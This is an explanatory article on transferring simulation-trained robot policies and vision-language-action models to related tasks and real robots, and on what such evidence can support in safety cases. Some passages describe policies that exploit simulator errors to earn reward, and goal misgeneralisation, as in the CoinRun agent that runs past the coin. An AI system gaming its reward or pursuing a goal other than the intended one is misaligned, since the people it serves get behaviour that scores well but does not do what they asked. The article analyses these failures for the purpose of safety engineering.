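# Transfer of simulation-trained robot policies to related tasks, and its use in safety cases

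## What are simulation-trained policies and safety cases?

A robot policy is the function that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. In many current robots, the policy is a neural network that engineers train in a computer simulation of the robot and its surroundings. They train it by reinforcement learning (RL), which is trial and error against a numerical score, and then copy the trained network onto a physical robot. A safety case, a term from safety engineering, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A developer may want to use a policy's record in simulation as evidence in a safety case for a robot that works near people.

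The example here is an invented robot with a wheeled base, a single arm with a two-finger gripper, and a camera. In homes it clears tables, carrying cups, plates and cutlery to a dish rack. In a warehouse the same model of robot moves totes, which are plastic boxes for storing and carrying goods, from shelves to a conveyor belt.

### The reinforcement learning loop

At each moment the robot, real or simulated, has an observation, such as a camera image and the angles of its joints. The policy maps that observation to an action, which is a command to the motors. The action changes the world slightly, the sensors produce a new observation, and a reward function written by engineers returns a number. For the table-clearing robot, the number might be 1 when the cup stands in the rack and 0 otherwise. A training algorithm then adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become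 more likely, and the loop repeats. One complete attempt at a task is called a rollout, and training consists of a very large number of rollouts.

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, give the standard formal version. The world has a state s, the full configuration of the robot and everything around it, which the sensors reveal only in part. A transition rule gives the next state from the current state and the action. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, makes early reward worth more than late reward. The best policy is the one with the highest expected value of

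r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps.

Training optimizes only this sum. If knocking over a glass does not reduce the reward or delay the cup, nothing in training discourages it. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) therefore treats the choice of rewards and costs as critical to whether such a system behaves safely.

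### Why the training happens in a simulator

An untrained policy moves more or less at random, so running one on an expensive robot arm in someone's kitchen is a bad idea. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) says that learning from scratch on the real system is likely to be "highly unsafe and time ...". In the setting it studies, someone also has to return the robot to its starting position by hand after every attempt.

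A simulator removes most of this. A simulated arm cannot break, resetting a scene takes no work, and thousands of copies of the scene can run side by side. *Isaac Lab* (2025), NVIDIA's technical report on its own simulator, gives speeds for two tasks run on eight graphics processors with 16,384 simulated scenes. Training an arm to open a cabinet drawer ran at more than 1.6 million steps per second, including learning time, and training it to grasp and lift an object ran at over 900,000. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and neither policy used a camera. Rendering images slows training, so a policy that needs a camera would train more slowly than these figures suggest. The report also points to simulating events that nobody wants to stage for real, such as high-speed collisions and hardware faults, which is particularly useful for safety work.

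Roboticists still commonly train policies in simulation and then deploy them on hardware, according to the survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (October 2026). This approach often requires techniques such as domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's appearance, geometry or physics during training so that the real world resembles one more variation. Using a simulation-trained policy on a real robot is called sim-to-real transfer, and the transfer is "zero-shot" if the developers use no real data for further training. Most recent successes of RL in robotics use zero-shot transfer, according to *SLAC* (2025), a paper on real-robot learning.

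But no simulator is exact. The differences between simulator and world that change how a policy behaves are called the reality gap. Friction and contact are a notorious source of these differences, because simulators simplify them to run fast. For example, if a simulated gripper can hold a mug by a sliver of its rim, training may well produce a policy that uses that grip, since it earns the reward, and the real robot will then drop the mug. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can score very well in simulation by exploiting such errors, and that transferring it to hardware can then endanger the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby.

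### Vision-language-action models

A policy can start from a large pretrained network, such as a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defines VLAs as systems that control the robot directly, which excludes systems that only choose from a set of ready-made skills ("grasp", "open"). The paper describes Google's RT-1, trained on 130,000 recorded attempts at 700 tasks, as the first VLA to unify a broad range of robot tasks. Its successor, RT-2, started from a model already trained on images and text from the internet, and that design has since become standard.

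OpenVLA, an open-source model that recurs in the research on transfer, uses one network to process instructions and generate motion. It converts a single camera image and the instruction into tokens, the units that a language model processes, and feeds them to a language model with seven billion parameters. The language model then outputs tokens that represent movement. OpenVLA divides the range of each component of the robot's command into 256 intervals and assigns each interval its own token, so the network generates motion the same way it would generate words.

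Developers adapt a VLA to a particular job with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), RL fine-tuning, or one followed by the other. SFT adjusts the model to shrink the difference between its predicted action and an expert's action at each step of recorded demonstrations. RL fine-tuning lets the model act and adjusts it to increase the discounted reward from its actions. If the gripper drifts two centimetres to the left of the cup, a model trained only to copy clean demonstrations is in a position that none of them contained. Its next action is likely to be a little worse, and the errors compound. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes this compounding of errors as the basic weakness of SFT. Under RL, the model makes such mistakes during training and is rewarded for recovering from them.

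*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trade-off between training efficiency and robustness, since online trial and error takes significantly more computation than copying. The extra computation can be manageable. Liu and colleagues first warmed up OpenVLA on 140 demonstrations, and their main RL runs then took about 42 hours on a single graphics processor.

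"Simulation-trained" can therefore describe either a small network trained only in simulation or a VLA trained first on recordings of many robots and then in simulation for only the last stage. When the VLA does well on a real table, the simulation training explains only part of its success.

### A ladder of related tasks

A related task is one the policy did not train on but that shares the training tasks' physics and visual statistics (how scenes look to the camera). The definition should distinguish degrees of relatedness, because a new tablecloth and a new house both make a task new, but the house is a larger change.

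*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) defines a task by its range of starting situations, its instruction, and a success function that scores the whole attempt as 1 or 0. A change to the task is visual if the opening images differ, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if an expert would have to act differently. A change can be of more than one kind. If the original task is "put carrot on plate", using a different table surface is a purely visual change, while swapping the carrot for a zucchini is all three. Changing the task to "put carrot in sink" is semantic and behavioural but not visual, because the opening image stays the same.

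Four rungs cover the cases that matter for the example robot.

| Rung | In the home | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Same task, new appearance | The usual cups on a patterned tablecloth, in evening light | The usual totes in another colour |
| 2. New objects or layout | A wine glass; plates among clutter | A taller tote; a shelf at another height |
| 3. New goal, same robot and physics | Put the plates in the sink instead of the rack | Tip the tote out instead of setting it down |
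| 4. New building | A stranger's flat | Another company's site |

The rungs are ordered by how much of the training situation has changed, which is only a rough guide to difficulty. Gao and colleagues found that open-source VLAs often struggle when the wording of an instruction changes, despite all the language in their pretraining, so a policy that copes with a new table can fail after a change that a person would hardly notice. The fourth rung differs from the others because a new building changes the lighting, furniture, objects and floor together, whereas the taxonomy covers single changes. It may also stretch the word "related", since a stranger's flat may not share the training kitchens' visual statistics. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot that can fold laundry in homes it has never seen, and say that the field has not yet achieved reliable generalisation of that kind.

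### Why transfer is plausible, and why nothing guarantees it

Much of what the table-clearing policy has to learn also applies to objects other than cups. It has to find the edge of an object in an image, bring the gripper to it without hitting the table, close the fingers, and lift. All of this still works if the new task looks similar to the camera and the same motor command has the same effect. *Learning to Act Through Contact* (2025) builds on this overlap by describing tasks through the contacts they require, meaning what should touch what, so that a single policy can serve several tasks. It also observes that RL policies usually train on a task-specific objective, which makes them hard to carry over to new situations without retraining. The third rung can be out of reach altogether, because a policy with no input for an instruction or a goal has no way to receive a new one.

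Even if it can, the sink task may require states that training never visited. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) defines a state as reachable if at least one policy could encounter it in the training scenes. If the simulated kitchen contained a sink, then holding a plate above it was reachable, even if the trained policy always went straight to the rack. More exploration during training could have covered that state. If no training kitchen had a sink, the state is unreachable, and success depends on whether the network correctly generalizes what it learned elsewhere.

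Their smallest example shows how this can fail. An agent must reach the centre of a cross-shaped grid. The four training versions each have a different starting arm and background colour. An agent that trains only along the best paths sees each colour paired with a single correct move, so it can learn to go by the colour and ignore its position. This rule would earn a perfect training score but be useless on a white background. If the agent instead trains on every state it can reach in each version, including those off the best path, each colour is no longer tied to a single move. A kitchen policy could learn a similar rule if, for example, the rack in the simulator always stood beside a window.

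Contact between objects also causes problems. The same laws of friction apply to setting a plate in a rack and sliding it under a tap, but the second task brings wet china against metal, and a policy trained only on the first has no practice with the forces involved. Weltevrede and colleagues study an easier version of the problem, in which training and test situations come from the same distribution, which is not guaranteed when a robot moves to a new building.

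### Claim, argument and evidence

Industries such as nuclear power, defence and car-making have used safety cases for six decades, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). A safety case has three parts: a claim about what is safe, for what use, and where; evidence, consisting of test results, analyses and records; and an argument for why that evidence, if sound, supports the claim. For the warehouse robot, the claim might be that moving totes of up to 15 kilograms, in aisles that only trained staff enter, exposes nobody to an unacceptable risk of injury. The evidence might include simulated rollouts and the test record of a safety function, which is a separately engineered protection such as a certified stop that works whatever the policy commands.

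The place and use specified in a safety case matter because, as Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, its arguments hold only while their stated context holds. Moving up the ladder can therefore break a safety case even when the policy transfers perfectly. The robot might carry boxes in a family home as well as it did in the warehouse, but the argument about trained staff no longer applies in a home with a toddler.

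### Failing at a task and causing harm

Paterson and colleagues also separate claims about safety from claims about performance or reliability. Bragg and Habli write that "incorrect outcomes are not always unsafe outcomes". They define a hazard as a potential source of harm, and an accident as the harm that results from an inadequately controlled hazard. For example, a robot that stops halfway to the rack and puts the cup back on the table has failed at its task but harmed no one.

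The reverse case, in which the robot completes its task but behaves unsafely, is more worrying. Suppose the robot clears the table in good time but swings a carving knife past a child's face on the way. A success function of the kind Gao and colleagues define returns 1 for this attempt if it checks only where the knife ended up. To catch the swing, someone has to write a safety requirement, such as a minimum distance between a blade and a person, and check every rollout against it. The violation rate is the share of all rollouts, successful or not, that break the requirement. A robot that never moves has a success rate of zero and, for this requirement, very probably a violation rate of zero too.

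Developers also use tests to rank policies. If version B clears more tables than version A both in the simulator and in real kitchens, the simulator has ranked them correctly, even if its success rates for both were far too high. A correct ranking is enough to decide which version to develop further, but it doesn't show how often either version will clear a given family's table, or how often it will hurt someone in the process.

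## Do trained policies handle related tasks inside the simulator?

When a robot fails at a new task in a real kitchen, it can be hard to tell whether the task or the kitchen caused the failure. Testing the policy on the new task in its training simulator avoids this problem, because only the task changes. In such tests, RL fine-tuning clearly helps with new surfaces, objects and positions. It helps less when the policy has to choose between several objects, and it has not reliably helped with entirely new goals.

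### New surfaces, objects and positions

Liu and colleagues compared RL with SFT in ManiSkill, a robot simulator. A simulated arm must pick up an object from a table and put it on a plate. Each training scene contains one of 16 objects on one of 16 table surfaces, plus a yellow plate, and the positions vary within a rectangle. The reward is 0.1 for grasping and holding the correct object and 1 for placing it.

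Liu and colleagues trained one copy of OpenVLA on the task with RL and another with SFT on demonstrations from a motion planner, a program that calculates a path for the arm. They tried up to 64,000 demonstrations to find out how much SFT could achieve. Success levelled off at about 16,000, so they used the policy trained on that number for the comparison. They tested both policies under changed conditions and averaged the success rates over three random seeds.

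| Test | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| New table surface | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| Strong distracting texture on the objects and arm | 55.7% | 63.0% |
| Reworded instruction | 67.2% | 89.1% |
| New object | 45.3% | 71.4% |
| Two new objects, one of them named in the instruction | 29.7% | 57.8% |
| Object and plate outside the usual area | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| Arm starts in an unfamiliar pose | 33.9% | 79.7% |
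| Object moves during the attempt | 28.6% | 74.5% |

RL scores higher than SFT in every row, but it also starts from a higher score, so it is fairer to compare how much of its original success each policy keeps. Under the distracting texture, SFT keeps 71% and RL keeps 67%. When the arm starts in an unfamiliar pose, SFT keeps 43% and RL keeps 85%. Liu and colleagues conclude that RL is about as robust as SFT to visual change, noticeably better with new objects and instructions, and far better when positions change.

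The likely reason is that trial and error takes the arm to more places. During RL, the gripper covered a wider area and a greater range of angles, while the SFT policy stayed close to the planner's paths. If a grasp failed or the object moved, the RL policy returned to it, but the SFT policy carried on. With one unfamiliar object, the SFT policy kept trying to grasp an item it was already holding. This exploration doesn't vary the images, however, and Liu and colleagues suspect that under both methods the policy's visual robustness came only from the 16 training tables.

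All of these tests are about putting an object on something, so they cover only the first two rungs of the ladder. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *π_RL*, reused the set-up and then went further up. Their models were π0 and π0.5, two VLAs from the company Physical Intelligence. OpenVLA generates movement as tokens, but these models start from random numbers and refine them, over a few steps, into a short sequence of motor commands. This technique, flow matching, is awkward to combine with RL. The algorithm that Chen and colleagues wanted to use, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), depends on the ratio

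ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

which compares the probability of action a in state s under the updated policy with its probability under the old one. PPO raises the ratio for actions that turned out better than expected and lowers it for actions that turned out worse. It also removes the incentive to push the ratio beyond a narrow band, here 0.8 to 1.2, so that one lucky rollout cannot transform the policy.

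Once a flow model has drawn its random starting numbers, it follows a fixed path to the final action. This makes the action's probability hard to compute, and the policy does not explore along the way. Chen and colleagues' main method, Flow-SDE, adds a controlled amount of random noise to one step of the path. The outcome of that step then follows a bell curve with a known centre and width, so PPO can compute its probability. The noise also makes the arm try slightly different movements. A variant, Flow-Noise, trains a small extra network to set the amount of noise and discards the network after training.

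For ManiSkill, Chen and colleagues expanded the training set to 17 receptacles, for 4,352 combinations of object, receptacle and table. Both models first learned to imitate 16,384 planner demonstrations and then trained with RL. The success rates for Flow-SDE were as follows.

| Test | π0, SFT only | π0, after RL | π0.5, SFT only | π0.5, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained tasks | 38.4% | 78.8% | 40.1% | 90.9% |
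| Visual change | 32.6% | 61.1% | 40.2% | 68.0% |
| Semantic change | 8.4% | 25.4% | 16.6% | 34.5% |
| Execution change | 13.2% | 31.5% | 22.4% | 45.4% |

RL improved every figure, and the policies clearly did more than memorise their training scenes. But π0.5 gained 51 percentage points on the trained tasks and only 18 to 28 on the changed ones. Chen and colleagues emphasise proportional gains, which they describe as comparable, at 126.7% on the trained tasks and 102.3% on the changed ones. In their own results, however, the first figure is for Flow-SDE and the second is for Flow-Noise. For Flow-SDE alone, the proportional gain on changed tasks is about 87%. Proportional gains also look larger when the starting success rate is low. Under semantic change, for example, the success rate more than doubled, but the robot still failed about two-thirds of the time.

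The categories also differ between the two papers. Chen and colleagues count reworded instructions as a visual change, and π0.5 scored 77.0% on these, which raises the visual average a little. Their semantic tests added a second object or a second receptacle to the table. After RL, π0.5 succeeded 37% to 50% of the time with an extra object, depending on the version of the test, and 22% to 29% of the time with an extra receptacle. These may be the most relevant numbers in the study, because a household robot will almost never find a table with only one object on it.

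To save memory, Chen and colleagues trained only the part of the model that generates movement, about 300 million of its 3.3 billion parameters, and froze the part that processes images and language. They suggest that this explains why the visual gains were smaller than the gains on trained tasks. It could also have limited the semantic gains.

In CALVIN, a second simulated benchmark, the whole scene changes at once. The robot has to complete five randomly chosen subtasks in a row, without anyone resetting the room. Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 in three scenes and tested it in a fourth with different textures, lighting and layout. RL in the first three scenes raised the success rate in the fourth from 61.3% to 79.1%. When they ran the RL in the fourth scene itself, the rate reached 87.0%, about eight points higher. The transfer to the fourth scene is a good result for a simulated version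 of the fourth rung, although the kinds of subtask were the same in all four scenes.

### New goals

Chen and colleagues tested new goals with MetaWorld, a collection of 50 simulated tasks, from simple reaching to using tools. Training π0.5 on all 50 with Flow-SDE raised its average success from 43.8% to 70.7%. They then used ML45, a version of the benchmark with 45 tasks for training and five held out for testing. Success rose consistently on the training tasks, but on the five test tasks it fluctuated throughout training and never settled at a higher level.

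The test is noisy because it has only five tasks, so a single task going from failure to success raises the average by 20 points. A real benefit should still have appeared as an upward drift, but Chen and colleagues found no significant improvement. They conclude that RL mainly refines how the model carries out movements and does little to extend it to new objectives. RL did preserve the ability the model already had on the five tasks after SFT, whereas further SFT often erodes such abilities.

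The frozen language component is again a possible explanation. Chen and colleagues lightly adjusted it on another benchmark and saw no clear benefit, but they measured success on trained tasks, so their result is little evidence about new ones.

*Exploring the Limits of Vision-Language-Action Manipulations in Cross-task Generalization* (2025) introduces AGNOSTOS, a larger benchmark of how well models handle new goals. The models learn from demonstrations rather than RL, but they are the kind of model that RL usually starts from. Each model trains on 18 simulated tasks, with 200 demonstrations per task, and then attempts 23 new tasks 75 times each without further training. Thirteen of the new tasks share a type of object or movement with the training tasks, and the other ten share neither.

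π0 was the best of the existing models and succeeded in 17.5% of its attempts. It averaged 21.7% on the thirteen closer tasks and about 12% on the ten more distant ones. The study's own method, X-ICM, did better. It gives a large language model written descriptions of 18 demonstrations from the training tasks and asks it for a sequence of gripper positions. With a 7-billion-parameter language model it reached 23.5%, and with a 72-billion-parameter model 30.1%. However, X-ICM also received the exact position of every object from the simulator, which a robot with a camera would have to estimate.

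The success rates behind these averages vary widely from task to task. π0 succeeded 85.3% of the time on a task with a fridge and never on a task with an umbrella. Its best score, 97.3%, was on a task with a USB device, in the group that supposedly has nothing in common with the training tasks. It averaged under 3% on the other nine tasks in that group. Most of the other models also did well on the USB task, so it may just be easy. Either way, a person's sense of which tasks are related is a poor guide to what a policy can do, so a developer who wants to know whether a robot can put plates in the sink has to test that task.

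### Why reward does not settle the goal

Suppose that p is the full distribution of tasks that a developer cares about, such as everything a family might ask of a table-clearing robot. Let G(π, T) be the expected return of policy π on task T, meaning the discounted sum of rewards averaged over many rollouts. The developer wants a policy with a high value of

J(π) = the expected value of G(π, T) when T comes from p.

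But training can only use a finite sample of tasks T₁, …, Tₙ, so what it maximises is

Ĵₙ(π) = [G(π, T₁) + … + G(π, Tₙ)] / n.

The generalisation gap is the difference Ĵₙ(π) − J(π). For a policy fixed in advance, the gap shrinks towards zero as the number of independently drawn tasks grows. For a trained policy, Ĵₙ(π) is likely to overestimate J(π), because training selected the policy for its high score on those same tasks.

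The new tasks may also come from a different distribution, with expected return J′(π). The total shortfall then has two parts:

Ĵₙ(π) − J′(π) = [Ĵₙ(π) − J(π)] + [J(π) − J′(π)].

Adding training tasks of the same kind shrinks the first bracket but does not change the second. The second bracket is large in AGNOSTOS by design, because its test tasks are unlike its training tasks.

This matters because many policies can usually score well on the sample. If two policies behave identically in every situation that arises in T₁, …, Tₙ, they earn the same reward, however differently they behave elsewhere. Training will produce one of them, but which one depends on factors other than the reward, such as the model's pretraining, the design of the network and chance.

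In Chen and colleagues' results, the Flow-SDE and Flow-Noise versions of π0.5 scored 90.9% and 89.7% on the trained ManiSkill tasks, but 36.2% and 54.7% in a test where the object changes position during the attempt. A developer who chose the version with the better training score would have picked the one that does much worse when the object moves.

The pick-and-place task also shows how a policy can learn the wrong goal. In Liu and colleagues' training scenes, there is only one object on the table, and the instruction names it. A policy that reads the instruction and a policy that grabs whatever is there both earn full reward. They differ only when a second object appears. If a policy with Flow-SDE's 90.9% success rate chose between two familiar objects at random, it would succeed about 45% of the time. The highest score that the Flow-SDE version of π0.5 achieved with an extra object was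 49.5%, which is weak evidence that it was using the instruction at all. (This is a rough calculation, since a second object can also get in the way of the gripper.)

Liu and colleagues' policy did better than chance on a similar test. It had seen only a yellow plate during training, so the receptacle's name had made no difference to its reward. It succeeded 75.0% of the time with one new receptacle and 59.9% with two, where choosing between them at random would have given about 37%. This ability most plausibly comes from pretraining, where OpenVLA learned what the words refer to. Pretraining can therefore favour the right policy when the reward doesn't distinguish it from others, but not reliably.

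Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a policy keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game OpenAI released in 2018 to study the generalisation gap. The player runs to the right past obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward for reaching a coin at the far end of the level. In 2022, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on the game and then moved the coin. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Going to the far right had earned the same reward as getting the coin on every training level, and the agent had learned to go to the far right.

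Suppose a table-clearing policy has trained only on scenes where every plate goes in the rack. Someone asks it to put the plates in the sink, and it picks up each one neatly and puts it in the rack. This would count as a failure in the success rate, just as dropping the plate would. Similarly, the MetaWorld results show that the policies didn't improve on the five new tasks, but not whether the arm was fumbling or competently doing something else.

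### Would more tasks solve the problem?

These training sets may have been too narrow, and a policy trained on enough different tasks might have to learn what its instructions mean. Chen and colleagues lean this way, and propose more diverse tasks and more varied instructions as the next step. CoinRun also gives the idea some support, since Langosco, Koch and colleagues found that the agent ignored the coin much less often if even a small share of the training levels had the coin somewhere else.

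The same result shows why counting tasks can be misleading. A thousand extra levels with the coin at the far right would not have helped, because both goals earn the same reward on all of them. Similarly, Chen and colleagues' 4,352 combinations vary the object, the receptacle and the table, but the goal is always to put the object on the receptacle. For learning to follow a new goal, they are closer to one task than to 4,352. Adding twenty scenes that each have two objects and an instruction naming one of them might well help more than adding another thousand objects.

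MetaWorld's results are harder to explain this way because its 45 training tasks have different goals, though 45 may be too few. Large-scale pretraining can also add variety, but AGNOSTOS suggests that the benefit can be small. OpenVLA, which was pretrained on a large collection of recordings from real robots, succeeded on 13.6% of attempts at the new tasks. PerAct, which was trained only on the 18 simulated training tasks, succeeded on 14.0%. π0 beat PerAct by only 3.5 percentage points. Some of the benefit of pretraining may have been lost because the recordings came from real robots and the test was in a simulator.

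High scores on multi-task benchmarks do not necessarily show that a policy can handle new tasks. On LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks, Chen and colleagues' Flow-Noise brought π0.5 to 98.3%, starting from an SFT model that had seen only 40 demonstrations. This is among the best multi-task results for RL from 2025, but the policy was tested on the same tasks it had trained on. Other work uses LIBERO to study transfer. *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025) pretrains a VLA on data that RL policies generated on 90 LIBERO tasks, then fine-tunes and evaluates it on four further sets that change the layout, the objects, the goals or the way tasks combine. Because the model is fine-tuned on the new sets, a good score shows that broad training made the new tasks easier to learn, which is useful to a developer, but not that the model could do them without further training.

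*Beyond Human Demonstrations* (2025) uses a stricter design, training models on the 90 tasks alone and testing them on 30 unseen ones with no further training. It compares sources of training data while keeping the number of tasks fixed, so it cannot isolate the effect of training on more tasks. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) can, because it uses separate training runs on 4, 16 and 64 LIBERO tasks. But all of LIBERO's tasks take place in similar tabletop scenes. An improvement between 4 and 64 tasks would be good evidence about another task in a similar scene, and much weaker evidence about one as different as tipping out a tote in a warehouse.

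Training on a wider range of tasks probably does help when the tasks vary the goal and keep everything else the same. For example, a simulated kitchen could have the same plates on the same table in every rollout, with instructions to put them in the rack in half of the rollouts and in the sink in the other half. A policy that ignored the instruction would fail half the time and lose reward. But engineers have to think of the distinction first, and a family will make requests that nobody anticipated.

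Another approach is to train the policy on each new goal as it comes up. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) treats fine-tuning as a crucial step in adapting a VLA to an unseen task and tries to reduce the work involved. It replaces the hand-built simulator with a world model, a network that predicts what the camera would see after each action and can simulate tasks it wasn't specifically trained on. A separate vision-language model judges whether the attempt succeeded and supplies the reward, so engineers don't have to build a new scene or write a new reward function for every task. The policy still needs this training before it attempts the task, and how well it learns now depends on two more networks, either of which can be wrong about what happened.

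## What happens when the policy moves to a real robot?

Testing a new task in the training simulator changes the task and keeps the world fixed. Moving to a real robot can do the reverse, keeping the task and changing the images and the physics. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, which is a difference between two environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference it makes to a particular policy π:

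performance gap = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

Here J is the expected return, though researchers often compare success rates instead. A policy that tolerates the reality gap can have a small performance gap, but the size depends heavily on the task. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the same training recipe for several tasks. Success rates fell from simulated to real tests by 3 percentage points for stacking bowls and by 56 for hitting a block with a hammer.

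### Perception, actuation and contact

The perception gap is the difference between simulated and real sensor readings. Many fast simulators model an ideal pinhole camera, which has no lens flare, no colour fringing and no distortion from scanning a moving scene line by line. Simulators also typically add the same kind of random error to every reading, whereas a real sensor's errors depend on the light, the temperature, the surface and how fast things are moving. For example, a depth camera tends to lose data at the edges of objects, where a gripper needs it.

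The actuation gap is the difference between how simulated and real robots move in response to the policy's commands. Most simulated motors respond instantly and in exact proportion to the command. Real motors lag, their gears have slack, and very small commands may produce no movement. The manufacturer's control software also filters and limits commands, often in ways the developer can't inspect. On a mobile robot, the joints can produce less force as the battery drains.

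Aljalbout and colleagues point out that real robots often have protections, such as virtual walls, that simulators usually leave out. A virtual wall is a boundary that the control software will not let the arm cross. A policy trained without virtual walls may react badly when one stops the arm short of where it was sent, because this never happened in training. Since a safety case may depend on such protections, developers have good reason to simulate them.

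Contact is part of a broader dynamics gap, which also includes wrong masses and robot arms that bend under load. When two real objects touch, their surfaces deform, friction changes with speed, and the contact can switch between sticking, sliding and separating. Simulators save time by treating contact as a few points, simplifying the friction law, or putting imaginary springs between objects. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) compared the contact models roboticists commonly use and found that some of these approximations can severely widen the reality gap.

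### Domain randomisation

Engineers rarely know the exact friction of a table or delay in a motor. Domain randomisation deals with this by training the policy on many possible values. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) was an influential early demonstration. A robot arm had to push a puck to a random target on a table after training only in a simulator that the researchers had barely calibrated.

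At the start of each rollout, their simulator drew a new set of physical parameters, from a total of 95 that it could vary. The mass of each part of the arm could be anywhere from a quarter of its default value to four times that value. The puck's friction coefficient ranged from 0.1 to 5, and the table's height from 73 to 77 cm. The policy attempted the task without access to these values, the training algorithm updated it, and the next rollout began with a new draw. Sensor noise and the delay between actions also varied from step to step within a rollout. If μ stands for the parameters and ρ for the distribution they come from, training maximises

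E_μ∼ρ [ E_τ [ r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T₋₁ ] ].

The inner average is over rollouts τ with one set of parameters, and the outer average is over sets of parameters.

The same idea works for SFT, with a loss to minimise instead of a reward to maximise. Let ξ be the simulator's settings, x an observation, y the demonstrated action, f the policy, and ℓ a measure of how far the policy's action is from the demonstrated one. Training then minimises the expected loss over sampled settings:

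L(f) = E_ξ∼p(ξ) [ E_x∼p(x|ξ) [ ℓ(f(x), y) ] ].

On the real arm, Peng and colleagues' best policy succeeded in 89% of 28 attempts, close to its 91% in simulation. A policy trained without randomisation failed all 10 of its attempts. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of randomisation, because only the best policy had a memory of what had happened so far. A policy with randomisation but no memory succeeded in 67% of 12 attempts, so randomisation accounted for most of the improvement and memory probably helped. Peng and colleagues suggest that a policy with memory can infer the physics as it goes, for instance from how far the puck slid after the last push. The best policy still succeeded 91% of the time when they stuck a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck.

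They also tested which parameters mattered by holding one kind fixed during training. The success rate on the real arm fell to 64% with fixed arm masses, 48% with fixed puck friction, 29% with a fixed delay between actions, and 25% without sensor noise. Each rate is based on only 12 to 27 attempts, so the exact order is uncertain, but timing and noise clearly mattered even though the task depends mainly on friction. The task was also relatively easy. A motion-capture system tracked the puck, so the policy never had to interpret an image, and the puck only had to stop within 7 cm of the target.

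### What randomisation assumes

Domain randomisation assumes that real conditions fall within the sampled range. Jin and colleagues express this as a condition on supports, where the support of a distribution is the set of outcomes it can produce:

supp(p_real) ⊆ supp(p_DR).

The randomised simulator must be able to produce every observation that can occur in the real world. If the simulated table's height varies between 73 and 77 cm and a family's table is 80 cm high, this condition is not met.

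Even when the condition holds, a policy can do badly in rare settings, because training optimises average performance and rare settings barely affect the average. If one simulated kitchen in a thousand has a wet, slippery worktop, a policy that drops every plate there loses at most 0.1 percentage points of its average success rate. The same policy would constantly drop plates in a home where the worktop is always wet.

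The training score is also likely to be too high, for the same reason as with a finite sample of training tasks. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimisation bias. Let J(θ) be the true average return of a policy with parameters θ over all possible simulator settings, and Ĵₙ(θ) its average over the n settings drawn for training. Then

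E [ max_θ Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max_θ J(θ) ≥ 0.

The expected bias cannot grow as n increases and usually shrinks, but Muratore and colleagues assume that the real robot's parameters come from the same distribution as the simulated ones.

*Point Bridge* (2026) notes that choosing the ranges often takes careful tuning and a lot of human effort. Some developers partly automate this. In *ADEPT* (2026), a project on dexterous manipulation, the ranges for physical parameters widen during training when the policy's success rate passes a threshold. Object mass can vary between half and three times its nominal value, and the scene's appearance changes with every camera frame.

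Another weakness of ordinary randomisation, according to Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, is that each rollout uses only one version of the physics, so the policy learns little about how differently the same action could have turned out. Their method simulates a set of versions together, as few as ten, and trains the policy to choose actions that allow for all of them. They report reliable zero-shot transfer on an object-catching task, which leaves little time to correct a mistake.

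### System identification

System identification takes the opposite approach and tries to find the right values. An engineer sends the real robot a series of commands and records what it does, then replays the same commands in the simulator. One measure of the mismatch is the replay error,

(1/T) Σₜ ‖sₜ(sim) − sₜ(real)‖²,

which is the average squared distance between the simulated and real states over T steps. The engineer adjusts friction, mass, delay and other parameters until the error is as small as possible, and then trains the policy in the corrected simulator. Some teams repeat the process, using data from each round of real tests to improve the simulator for the next.

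System identification and domain randomisation only work as well as the simulator's equations allow. In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) fitted the contact parameters of three popular simulators to recordings of real impacts. For a cube tossed onto a table, the fitted simulators reproduced impacts without bounce surprisingly well, but they generally failed to reproduce bouncing. If no parameter values give the right behaviour, neither fitting the parameters nor randomising them over a wider range will produce it. One remedy is to train a neural network on the remaining errors and use it to correct the simulator's predictions, though this needs real data from the situations where accuracy matters.

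The correct simulator settings also change as gears wear and motors heat up, so a simulator that matched a warehouse robot in January may not match it in December. Because of this, and because measurements are never exact, many developers estimate the settings they can and then vary them randomly around those estimates during training.

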